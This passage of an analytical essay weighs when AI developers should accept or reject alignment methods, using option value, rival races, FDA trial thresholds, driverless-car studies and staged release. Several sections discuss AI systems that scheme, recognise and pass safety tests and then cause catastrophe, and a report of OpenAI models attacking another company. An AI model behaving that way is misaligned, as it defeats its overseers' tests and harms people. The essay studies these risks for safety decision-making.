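Now suppose the developer can wait a year, after which new evidence will show whether the method is sound. The delay reduces the benefit of a sound method from 100 to 90, but the developer will never accept an unsound one. Waiting is therefore worth 90% × 90, or 81. The option value is the difference between the value of waiting and that of the better immediate choice, which here is 81 − 50, or 31.

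This argument supports postponing the decision but not permanently rejecting the method. In the example, waiting is far better than a final refusal because a developer that waits can still refuse later.

The practical importance of option value varies widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008), by contrast, found a large option value when they asked 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake. On average, waiting a year to learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

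### What has to be true for waiting to pay

Refusing now has option value only if the opportunity will still exist later, new evidence will arrive in the meantime, and the people who refused will be able and willing to change their minds.

Unlike a forest, which will probably still be there next year, a developer's opportunity to use an alignment method may disappear. By the time its reviewers approve the method, the company may have replaced the system they tested it on with a much stronger one. Bostrom similarly warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends. The developer would then face a more dangerous decision than the one it postponed.

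New evidence is just as important. In the example, if the developer waits a year and learns nothing, accepting the method is worth 41, compared with 50 for accepting at once. Some evidence comes too slowly to help. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% chance of causing one would pass all of its first five tests only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the tests would soon expose it. But a system with a 20% chance would pass all five 33% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would do so 59% of the time. After five passes, the developer would still have little idea which of these two it had.

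Bostrom also stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect deployment. A company might refuse a method, move its authors to other projects and tell regulators that the method is unsafe. If good evidence for the method arrived a year later, the managers would have to reverse themselves in public to adopt it.

Waiting can be the worse choice even if each of these conditions will probably hold. In the example, if each has an independent 80% chance of holding, waiting is worth about 47, slightly less than accepting now. This assumes that the developer gets nothing if the opportunity disappears or its managers won't reconsider, and that it accepts the method anyway if no evidence arrives.

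### When a rival can act during the wait

In the forest example, nobody else can clear the land while the government decides. Suppose instead that a rival AI company may launch during the developer's year of waiting, and that the first launch settles the outcome. As before, a safe launch has a benefit of 100 and an unsafe one a harm of 400. The table shows how likely the rival must be to launch first for the option value to disappear.

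| Chance that the rival's system is safe | Expected value if the rival goes first | Chance of the rival going first at which the option value disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 100% |
| 80% | 0 | 38% |
| 70% | −50 | 24% |
| 50% | −150 | 13% |

If the rival's system has at most a 50% chance of being safe, a 13% chance that it goes first is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting.

The break-even chance also depends on how sure the developer is of its own method. A developer that is only 75% sure would expect to do harm by accepting now, but would gain a lot by finding out whether the method is sound. It should keep waiting against the rival with even odds unless that rival has at least a 43% chance of going first. Competition is therefore a much better reason to accept a method that is already nearly good enough than to accept a doubtful one.

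### When there is too little time for people to check

The claim that refusal is irreversible is most persuasive for automated alignment research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, considers when a developer should defer to its AI systems. Deferring fully means letting the systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People would no longer check each step and could not contain the systems if they proved seriously misaligned.

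Even a fairly careful company might choose to defer. Suppose it has a lead of one to 12 months and faces dangers from outside, such as a reckless competitor or another company's misaligned system. To deal with these dangers, its staff must assess threats, negotiate with governments and rivals, and work out how to align more powerful AI. Much of this work requires hard judgements that no test can settle, and the company may have too few people to make them in time.

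Suppose a rival will have a dangerous system in three months and the company's staff would need 25 years to do the necessary work alone. They would have to work 100 times faster. If people still check everything important, AI help might make the staff ten times faster, so they would finish only a tenth of the work. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems no more capable than top human experts might run over 30 times faster than people, and the company could run many copies. Without human checks, these systems might finish in time.

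On these assumptions, the company is betting that its systems are trustworthy if it defers to them, or that no catastrophe will happen before people can do the checking if it insists on human checking. Once a catastrophe has happened, it is too late for the company to accept the help it refused.

The conclusion depends heavily on the invented figure of 25 years. If the staff needed only two and a half years, the tenfold speedup would be enough for them to check everything. Nobody has measured how much work such a company would face, or how much faster people could do it while still checking the results.

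The chance that deferring would succeed is equally uncertain. Redwood Research guesses that AI systems that are already aligned and competent enough to make their successors better would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a lead of about a month. Suppose the company's systems have an 80% chance of meeting this standard, and deferring always ends in catastrophe if they don't. If the success rate is 90% when they do, deferring succeeds 72% of the time overall. The company should then defer only if the risk from not deferring is above 28%.

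Redwood Research thinks deferring to AI systems could be right even if it would probably fail, if the next company would almost certainly do worse. With very little time left, a developer might even defer to systems that it thought were probably scheming. But Redwood Research sees this as a plan for an emergency, and it would much prefer to buy more time for safety work.

### Why an early handoff need not be a quick one

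Redwood Research wants developers to hand over the work early, to AI systems only slightly more capable than it requires. Stronger systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be schemers. A developer would still spend most of its lead preparing. With a six-month lead, for example, it might spend five months making the handoff safer and leave one for the AI systems to use.

A company that refuses to hand over work to an AI system may lose the chance to do so later, even if no rival has launched. Suppose it has a sound method for aligning a fairly weak system but insists that people check all the work. Three months later, the weak system no longer has time to finish. The company trains a stronger system, which is harder to trust, and the training uses up more of the company's lead. The method it rejected may not be sound for the new system.

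The irreversible mistake is to keep building stronger AI systems while putting off the question of whether to trust them. Redwood Research thinks companies are biased towards this mistake because handing decisions to AI sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model. Managers may keep delaying the handoff while capabilities grow, and may even cite safety as their reason for training stronger systems. Redwood Research would welcome a slowdown in capabilities that gave people more time to prepare.

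Still, the argument leaves out much of what makes deferring frightening. Redwood Research mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, so that behavioral tests of the AI systems are not badly misleading. It acknowledges that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming confident about a handoff. The 90% estimate therefore offers little reassurance to a developer that has not ruled out scheming.

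Waiting also gives the careful company more chances of rescue. Its rival might fail, a government might step in, or the companies might agree to slow down. If the company's AI systems are schemers, handing over in the fifth month instead of the first allows four more months for one of these to happen before the chance is lost. A company should therefore use the lead it has, and defer to its AI systems when more preparation would help less than giving them more time.

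### How a temporary refusal could become permanent

Refusal could become irreversible even without a rival. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent.

One possible cause is that people often care far more about what happens now than about what happens soon, which can make them postpone an unpleasant decision again and again. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water.

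Suppose officials think launching an AI system has immediate downsides of 10, mostly from the risk, and later benefits of 15. They give anything in the future only 60% of its full weight. A launch next year looks worthwhile because they count the downsides as 6 and the benefits as 9. When next year comes, the downsides are immediate and count as 10, while the benefits still count as 9. The officials postpone for another year, intending to launch at the end of it, and then do the same again.

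Bostrom points out that a refusal could also last forever without anyone being inconsistent. If the people who decide are never very old or very sick, each generation may prefer to wait a few decades for a safer launch. After those decades, new people are in charge and have the same reason to wait.

He considers endless postponement theoretically possible but expects competition to prevent it in most cases. Postponement is more worrying if one developer dominates the field, or if an international body has wide discretion over timing. A strict worldwide ban would leave nowhere for work to continue. A ban is also more likely to last if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

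The risk that a refusal becomes permanent therefore tends to be lower when the risk of being overtaken is higher. A company with several close rivals is unlikely to refuse forever, but one of them may launch first. A global authority need not worry about rivals if its controls work, but if it never reached a decision, nobody else could launch. OpenAI's 2026 training pauses lasted days or weeks, so recent experience gives little reason to expect one company's refusal to become permanent.

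On the impersonal view, even a small chance of permanently losing a good future matters a great deal. By Bostrom's earlier estimate, a 0.1% chance of never reaching one is as bad as a million-year delay. But rejecting one alignment method rarely creates such a chance, because developers can usually find or adopt another. The concern applies mainly to refusals that rule out every method, such as a ban on very capable AI.

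Refusing now can also make it harder to refuse later. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. This matters to anyone who wants to preserve options, because a later pause is one of them.

### Which mistakes can people recover from?

Both choices may be irreversible without being equally bad. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes two more useful meanings: one from economics, which concerns the value of staying flexible while the future is uncertain, and one from environmental ethics, which concerns harms that differ in kind from ordinary losses.

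A company that delays a medical AI system by a month can never recover that month, but it can still release the system. A company that loses its lead has fewer choices. If people lose control of the future, the loss is of a different kind, and they have no way to correct it.

Being overtaken could lead to that last outcome, but only if the rival's system also fails. If it works, people get most of the benefits and the developer mainly loses its position. If it starts to cause trouble, a government might shut it down, or the rival might adopt the developer's method. Neither remedy would be available if the developer had already handed control to a misaligned system of its own.

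In the earlier example, where a rival's system had even odds of being safe, waiting was a mistake if the rival had more than a 13% chance of launching first. If people could recover from being overtaken half the time, and then do as well as if the rival had not launched, the break-even chance would rise to 27%. Anyone who argues that refusal is irreversible should therefore explain why people could not recover.

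Accepting a method is not always irreversible either. The OECD notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. For example, a new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one, but its ecology will be different. Similarly, a company can retrain a chatbot. If the developer in the example could withdraw an unsound method early enough to cut the harm from 400 to 40, accepting now would be worth 86, which is more than waiting is worth.

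Deferring to AI systems is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. It would preserve people's options if, as Redwood Research wants, the systems stayed under human direction and people still made the most important long-term decisions. If the systems are scheming, people might still recover from deferring to fairly weak ones, but Redwood Research does not consider this a promising hope.

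Climate policy poses a similar problem. If a country waits for better science, it may allow warming that nobody can reverse, but if it acts at once, it may spend money it cannot recover. An analysis has to allow for both, as the OECD explains, so pointing to the irreversible loss on one side is not enough to decide between them.

### Can every competitor use the argument?

Any AI company can say it must act now because a worse one is close behind. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at most one is right, but all three have a reason to hurry.

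Suppose two companies are each 90% sure of their own method. Each thinks the other's system has only a 50% chance of being safe and that the other has a 20% chance of going first. Since 20% is above the break-even chance of 13%, each accepts its method at once. In fact, the two systems are equally likely to be safe, so neither company had reason to fear waiting. Because they misjudged each other, they get a launch worth 50 when they could have had one worth 81.

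Some leaders may also care more about winning than about avoiding a catastrophe. Redwood Research imagines a company whose leaders would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves and a 30% chance of an AI takeover than a 20% chance of building it and no risk of takeover. Such leaders would find it convenient to believe that refusal is irreversible.

The argument may still be correct, but a company's own claim that it cannot wait is weak evidence for it. The claim is more credible if outsiders have compared the company with its rivals and agree that the rivals are more dangerous. A company that says it has no time to check its systems while it keeps training stronger ones is less credible, because that training contributes to the shortage of time.

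### What if refusal is only partly irreversible?

A developer can estimate how likely a particular refusal is to become irreversible, and what would happen if it did, without deciding whether refusal is irreversible in general.

In the example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival with even odds goes first, and another 10% chance that the developer's managers never reopen the question. Waiting is then worth 80% × 81 − 10% × 150, or 49.8, about the same as accepting now. Waiting would be worth 57.9 with only the risk from the rival, and 72.9 with only the risk from the managers. Two fairly small risks together remove the advantage of waiting, though neither would alone.

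Losing that advantage does not make it right to accept. If the developer in the example had to accept the method now or never, it should still refuse unless it was at least 80% sure that the method was sound. At 60% confidence, accepting would have an expected value of −100. An irreversible refusal may still be correct, unless what would happen instead of accepting is even worse.

Whether a developer should wait also depends on the reason for its doubts. Redwood Research advises against delaying a handoff much over failures that people or the AI systems themselves would notice before serious harm occurred. Such failures would leave time to reverse the decision. A developer that fears hidden scheming has a much better reason to wait, if it is running tests that could expose the scheming before the developer loses its lead.

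## Which error is more common, and would a wrong rejection be noticed?

If a developer relies on an unsound alignment method, the system may misbehave, and somebody may notice. If the developer rejects a sound one, nothing happens that would reveal the mistake. A list of known errors will therefore contain mostly false acceptances, even if false rejections are more common.

### Why false rejections are hard to see

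Statisticians call it the problem of selective labels when decision-makers learn the outcome only in the cases they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge can find out whether a defendant would reoffend only by releasing them before trial. Lenders and admissions officers likewise don't learn how the applicants they reject would have done.

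Suppose an AI company's reviewers accepted 100 alignment methods, of which 10 later failed, and rejected 900. If 10 of the rejected methods were sound, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common. If 300 were sound, wrong rejections were 30 times as common. The company's records would look the same in both cases. Which case is closer to the truth depends largely on how many proposed methods are sound, which nobody knows.

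Reviewers are slow to correct themselves because wrong rejections are harder to notice than wrong acceptances. A visible failure gives them a reason to raise the bar, but a wrong rejection rarely produces an event that would lead them to lower it. *The road not taken*, a psychology paper, describes a similar pattern in social life. Someone who talks only to people with friendly faces never finds out whether they were wrong about the others. Similarly, a developer that refuses all AI-written methods because it distrusts them will get little evidence that could change its mind.

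Unlike the judge, alignment reviewers can try a rejected method on a small model, but that doesn't show whether the method would have worked on the system it was meant for.

False acceptances can go unnoticed too. A misaligned system might behave well while people are watching, and its developer would then record the method as a success. The errors people know about are therefore mostly the less dangerous false acceptances.

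### Has a developer ever rejected a sound method?

A clear case of false rejection would need a record that a developer refused or delayed a method, and later evidence that the method worked on the systems it was proposed for. Two episodes from 2026 come closest: Anthropic's inconclusive trial of an AI-written method on Claude Sonnet 4, and the OpenAI training that may have been ready before the attack on Hugging Face. Both lack the later evidence.

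The shortage of clear cases of false rejection is weak evidence either way, because false rejections would be hard to document even if they happened every month. Someone who believes they are common needs another kind of evidence. Researchers in two other fields have used models to estimate the harm caused by refusals.

### What does refusing a good drug cost?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a bad drug or refuse a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, argues that only the first error corrects itself. Doctors can trace the patients a harmful drug injures, and the agency can withdraw it. Patients who die for lack of a good drug usually don't know that it would have saved them.

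*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strict the agency should be if it counted both groups. By convention, a useless drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and trial designers usually accept about a 20% chance of missing a drug that works. They use the same figures for mild and deadly diseases.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the calculation in detail in an earlier version with the same title. A correct decision causes no loss. If N people have the disease, the loss from approving a useless drug is N × c₁, where c₁ is the harm that side effects do to each patient. The loss from refusing an effective drug is N × c₂, where c₂ is the severity of the disease. The trial also causes losses. If the drug is useless, everyone who takes it in the trial suffers its side effects. If it works, each patient added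 to the treatment group delays it for everybody, and the loss from that delay is 1/25,000 of the loss from refusing the drug.

To measure severity, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American health data from 2010. They added a disease's deaths to the years people lived with it, weighting each year by how much health they lost, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The result runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for death. The side effects of medical treatment came to 0.07, which they used as c₁ for every drug. They assumed an even chance that a new drug works, and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

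The last column below uses the earlier acceptance threshold, where c₁ is the loss from a false acceptance and c₂ is the loss from a false rejection.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best number of patients in each group | Best chance of passing a useless drug | How sure to be before approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 13% |
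| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 28% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 58% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

Someone with pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing one that works. The best trial for such a drug is therefore more lenient, and also smaller, since a large trial takes longer. Of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined, the usual 2.5% false-positive rate is too strict for 20 and too lenient for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The 2019 article has similar results, with a best rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

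These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective one rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. If most new drugs don't work, the standard should be stricter. A lenient regulator might also attract weaker drugs, an effect the model doesn't include. But whatever the exact numbers, a single standard can't be right for both the deadliest and the mildest diseases.

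The convention has lasted. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) covers methods that can use what researchers knew before a trial, but the first approach it proposes for designing a trial is still to control how often a useless drug would pass.

### What does waiting for near-perfect driverless cars cost?

In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND studied a similar choice, between letting people buy driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver and waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They compared the options in 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how fast the cars improve and how quickly people buy them.

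RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of the miles Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

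In the long run, waiting did not save more lives in any of the futures that Kalra and Groves examined. This is partly because driverless cars improve with experience on the road, so keeping them off the road slows their improvement. Waiting and releasing the cars earlier saved about the same number of lives only when the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

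They did not recommend selling the cars the moment they beat human drivers. Kalra warned that a crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, perhaps with the greatest loss of life of all. Suppose that only an early launch risks such a backlash, and that it would wipe out all 1.1 million lives saved. Launching early would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above 47%. But Kalra thought the right standard probably lay between the two extremes, and Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report as also suggesting a middle ground. (Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND says this had no influence on the report.)

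The calculation also assumes that the cars' safety is known. But there was no accepted way to tell when a car was 10% safer than a human driver, and Canadian Underwriter reports earlier research finding that road tests could take decades to prove it. The 520,000 lives are those lost by demanding too much from cars of known safety. An alignment reviewer has the further problem of not knowing how good the method is.

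### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both studies show that a cautious rule can lead to many deaths without a scandal. Neither gives a figure that a developer of very capable AI could use, because in both fields the harm from a false acceptance is limited. A useless cancer drug harms only the people who take it. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if driverless cars did 1% of the driving and turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year. Regulators could also withdraw their approval in either case.

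Without that limit, the drug thresholds would be much higher. Suppose a useless drug for pancreatic cancer also had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Counting lost health in equivalent deaths, the expected loss from approving it would rise from about 1,600 to about 800,000. The loss from refusing a good drug would still be about 16,000, so the regulator would have to be 98% sure that the drug worked, instead of 9%.

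The two studies are a better guide to remedies for everyday failures such as sycophancy, because a company can easily reverse those remedies. A reviewer who demands near certainty about such a remedy is probably making the same mistake as a regulator who demands near-perfect cars.

### Why one mistaken developer may be enough

Even if most AI developers are too cautious, the outcome may depend on the least cautious one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do good, and the estimates contain random errors. If the action is harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough to make it happen.

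Suppose five developers consider relying on the same unsound method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is 41%. With ten developers, that chance would be 65%. For N developers who each accept the method with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Real developers' errors are correlated, since developers read the same research and use similar tests. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be back at 10%. The true figure is probably between that and the figure for independent errors.

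Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will adopt a sound method. If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, all five will do so only 0.2% of the time. But one developer's good decision does not align the others' systems, and on average 30% of the developers would still go without a method that works.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, where any member of a group can block an action. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The same can happen inside an AI company. If five reviewers must all approve a method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound one, the company rejects it 41% of the time. So each company can be too reluctant to use new methods while the industry is still too likely to include one company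 that trusts a bad method.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, hold a vote or become more cautious individually. In one of their models, with four people who cannot communicate, each should act only if the benefit they estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. A developer that wants to use a method its competitors have all rejected should at least find out why they rejected it.

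This advice would also produce more false rejections, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this admission as a reason to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that societies used to discourage independent action so strongly that a bias towards it may have been useful. Whether their advice suits AI developers therefore depends on whether the other pressures on developers encourage or discourage independent action.

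### Commercial pressure and the fear of blame

The developers in the model care only about the common good, but real developers also want customers and investors. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of wrongly accepting an unsound method from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five developers would accept it would rise from 41% to 67%.

Commercial pressure to launch AI systems could lead the same company to reject a sound alignment method as well as accept an unsound one. If the company can't launch until it has a method it trusts, its managers will want the reviewers to approve one. If the launch date is fixed and the method would be expensive or make the model less useful, the managers have a reason to leave it out even if it is sound.

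Reviewers have more to fear from a visible failure than from a wrong rejection. *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, published by CEI, an American group that campaigns against regulation, cites Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA. He said that the agency could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count. CEI has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

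AI reviewers are in a similar position. California sued OpenAI after its models attacked another company. Suing a developer for rejecting a sound method would be much harder, because the plaintiff would have to prove that the method would have worked.

Whether the pressure to reject or the pressure to accept is stronger depends on who makes the final decision. A review board that can block a launch is likely to reject too much, while managers who can overrule the board are likely to accept too much. OpenAI showed signs of both pressures in 2026. It paused work after embarrassing incidents, but released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers could not tell whether the model was safe.

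### What happened when OpenAI withheld GPT-2?

OpenAI leaned towards caution in 2019 when it withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned that people would misuse it. Although GPT-2 was not an alignment method, the case is still useful because OpenAI explained its decision and later reported what it had learned.

OpenAI first released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and then released larger ones in stages. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes OpenAI as saying that the delay would leave time to analyse the risks and that experience with small versions would guide decisions about large ones. By August it had released the third version, with 774 million parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* announced that the largest would follow in a few months unless misuse or its partners' research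 changed the plan.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, after nine months. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a survey in which people gave the largest version's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

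At the time, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as practice. He said that developers of more powerful systems would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that somebody had to create them.

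The lack of misuse does not show that OpenAI was wrong to wait. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. But because OpenAI kept releasing larger versions, it could watch how people used them and revise its opinion. If it had refused in February to release any larger version, it would have had much less evidence that its fears were exaggerated.

### Will society block AI until alignment is convincing?

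OpenAI withheld GPT-2 voluntarily, but in 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that society might impose far stricter caution on developers of very capable AI. He doubted that anyone would let a company deploy a system widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He thought the ability to align a system could well turn out to be what limits its deployment.

Aschenbrenner based this partly on the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020 most Americans were paying little attention to the virus, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. He expected a similarly sudden and clumsy response to AI as its powers became obvious, with pressure from the press, employees and governments. He thought the response might be too cautious, but accepted that it might also achieve nothing.

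Aschenbrenner argued that a developer would need a solution so clear that there was broad agreement that it worked, and that "probably not" would be an unacceptable answer to whether a system might run out of control. If he is right, false rejections could become common, because requiring broad agreement gives sceptics something close to a veto. A method could be sound, and its developer could have good evidence for it, but it might still not convince enough people. Aschenbrenner himself concluded that companies should invest much more in alignment, even if all they wanted was to win the race.

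The prediction has not had a proper test. Nobody stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra, but few people thought that model might destroy humanity. Officials find it easier to block a system after a frightening incident than to judge the alignment method behind it. A public backlash could therefore hold back a developer with a sound method as firmly as a developer without one, particularly if a competitor was at fault for the incident.

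## Can the cost of delay be reduced without accepting the method outright?

A developer that isn't ready to rely on an alignment method has options besides refusing it and waiting. It can schedule most of its review for when researchers learn fastest, let test results set the launch date, or use the method only where mistakes would do little harm. It can also check the method faster, or get its rivals to wait too. None of these options removes every cost of delay, and some add new costs.

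### Why a late pause can buy more than an early one

Safety research may progress at very different speeds before and after a very capable system exists. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom calls the time before it exists Phase 1. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop methods that seem likely to carry over, but not knowing which algorithms the final system will use limits what they can test. Phase 2 begins when a developer has a system it could deploy and researchers can work on it directly.

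Bostrom splits Phase 2 into four parts. The first is weeks or months of very rapid progress, and the second is a year of fairly rapid progress. For several years after that, progress is about as slow as in Phase 1, because researchers have already solved the easier problems. In the last part, only fundamental research remains and the risk hardly falls.

The table shows how this might work for a system with a launch risk of 20% when it first becomes deployable. The rates and lengths are only illustrative.

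| Period | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 months | 70% | 13.4% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.0% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 7.8% |
| Next 25 years | 2% | 4.7% |

Suppose the developer can pause for only one year. If it pauses before the system exists, when the risk falls by 5% a year, it will launch at a risk of 19% instead of 20%. If it pauses as soon as the system exists, it will launch at a risk of about 11%.

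On the person-affecting view, the best pause in this example is 16 months, because after that the launch risk falls by only half a percentage point a year, while about 2.5% of existing people die each year. On the impersonal view, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best pause is about 31 years and the overall chance of success is 92.4%. But a 16-month pause raises that chance from 80% to 89.8%, so even someone willing to wait decades would get most of the benefit in the first 16 months.

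Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, and his calculations allow for people who discount the future and dislike gambling with their lives. For a wide range of launch risks, the best pause in Phase 2 lasts months or a few years. If the decision-maker can also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, it is often best to hurry through it. In one of his examples, the system would normally be five years away, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

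This advice is risky for a developer that may not be able to stop when the system is ready, because rivals may be close behind and investors impatient. If it hurried through Phase 1 and then skipped the pause, it would launch sooner and at a higher risk. The burst of fast progress is also a guess, because nobody has yet had such a system to work on. If the system could mislead the people testing it, safety work might become harder.

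The best length for a pause also depends on new dangers and on progress against ageing. Bostrom thinks nearly complete systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by raising the stakes between governments until they go to war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. A breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to lengthen it. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon drop by 90%, they could wait 50 years with the same risk of death they now face in less than ten.

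The model gives a developer with a doubtful alignment method a reason to save much of the review until the real system has been built. Each month of delay then reduces the launch risk more than it would earlier, and the benefits arrive sooner than they would after a long early pause. But people still die during the later pause, and the developer still needs a long enough lead over competitors to complete it.

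### Letting test results set the date

Bostrom also models a developer that, unlike the one in the earlier examples, doesn't know its launch risk. When its system first becomes deployable, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk on the same kind of schedule as before. The developer tests the system again each time the risk has fallen by 20% of its value at the last test. As in the earlier example of Bostrom's tests, the chance of failing equals the current risk.

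The developer revises its estimate after each result. Applying these rules gives the following average launch risks.

| Tests so far | Ignoring the results | Passed every test | Failed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| 3 | 26% | 9% | 47% |

A developer that fixed its launch date at the third test, whatever the results, would launch at an average risk of 26%. A developer that responded to the results could launch at 13% risk after two passes, or keep working after two failures. The best plan is therefore a rule that bases the launch on test results.

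Bostrom finds the best rule numerically, by comparing launching with waiting at intervals of about 18 days. The rule usually leads to a short delay. The developer typically launches within a year or two if the system was fairly safe initially, and waits longer if it was very dangerous. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The overall gain looks small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. Real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on next.

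Most of the information arrives early. At the rates in the first table, the developer would run three tests in about 15 months and then wait about four years for the fourth. In the meantime, it could use a more sensitive test only if one had been invented.

The rule also depends on the tests measuring the right thing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system can recognise tests, will pass all of them and will cause a catastrophe once launched. After three passes, the launch risk would be about 27% instead of 9%. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident without exposing such a system.

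A good rule for ending a review lets a sound method through once the evidence is strong and holds back an unsound one for as long as it keeps failing. It doesn't stop a rival from launching between tests.

### Using the method where mistakes are cheap

A developer can also use a method before fully trusting it. It might apply the method to a small share of a chatbot's conversations, or to a research assistant that can't send messages outside the company, and widen its use as evidence builds up.

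In the earlier chatbot example, a 26-week review let through 1.3 million harmful false claims that a sound method would have prevented. If the company instead used the method in a fifth of conversations from week 5 and in half of them from week 13, it would prevent about 430,000 of those claims, or a third. If the method turned out to be harmful, the company could withdraw it before most users had encountered it.

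The company should decide beforehand what evidence would justify each step. For example, it might widen use after checking 3,000 conversations and finding no serious new failure. If serious failures occurred in one conversation in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the company would have to check three million conversations. It should also decide beforehand what would make it narrow the method's use again, since a product team that depends on the method may be slow to give it up.

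Some companies already tie their precautions to a model's abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer could likewise ask for stronger evidence for an alignment method at each level.

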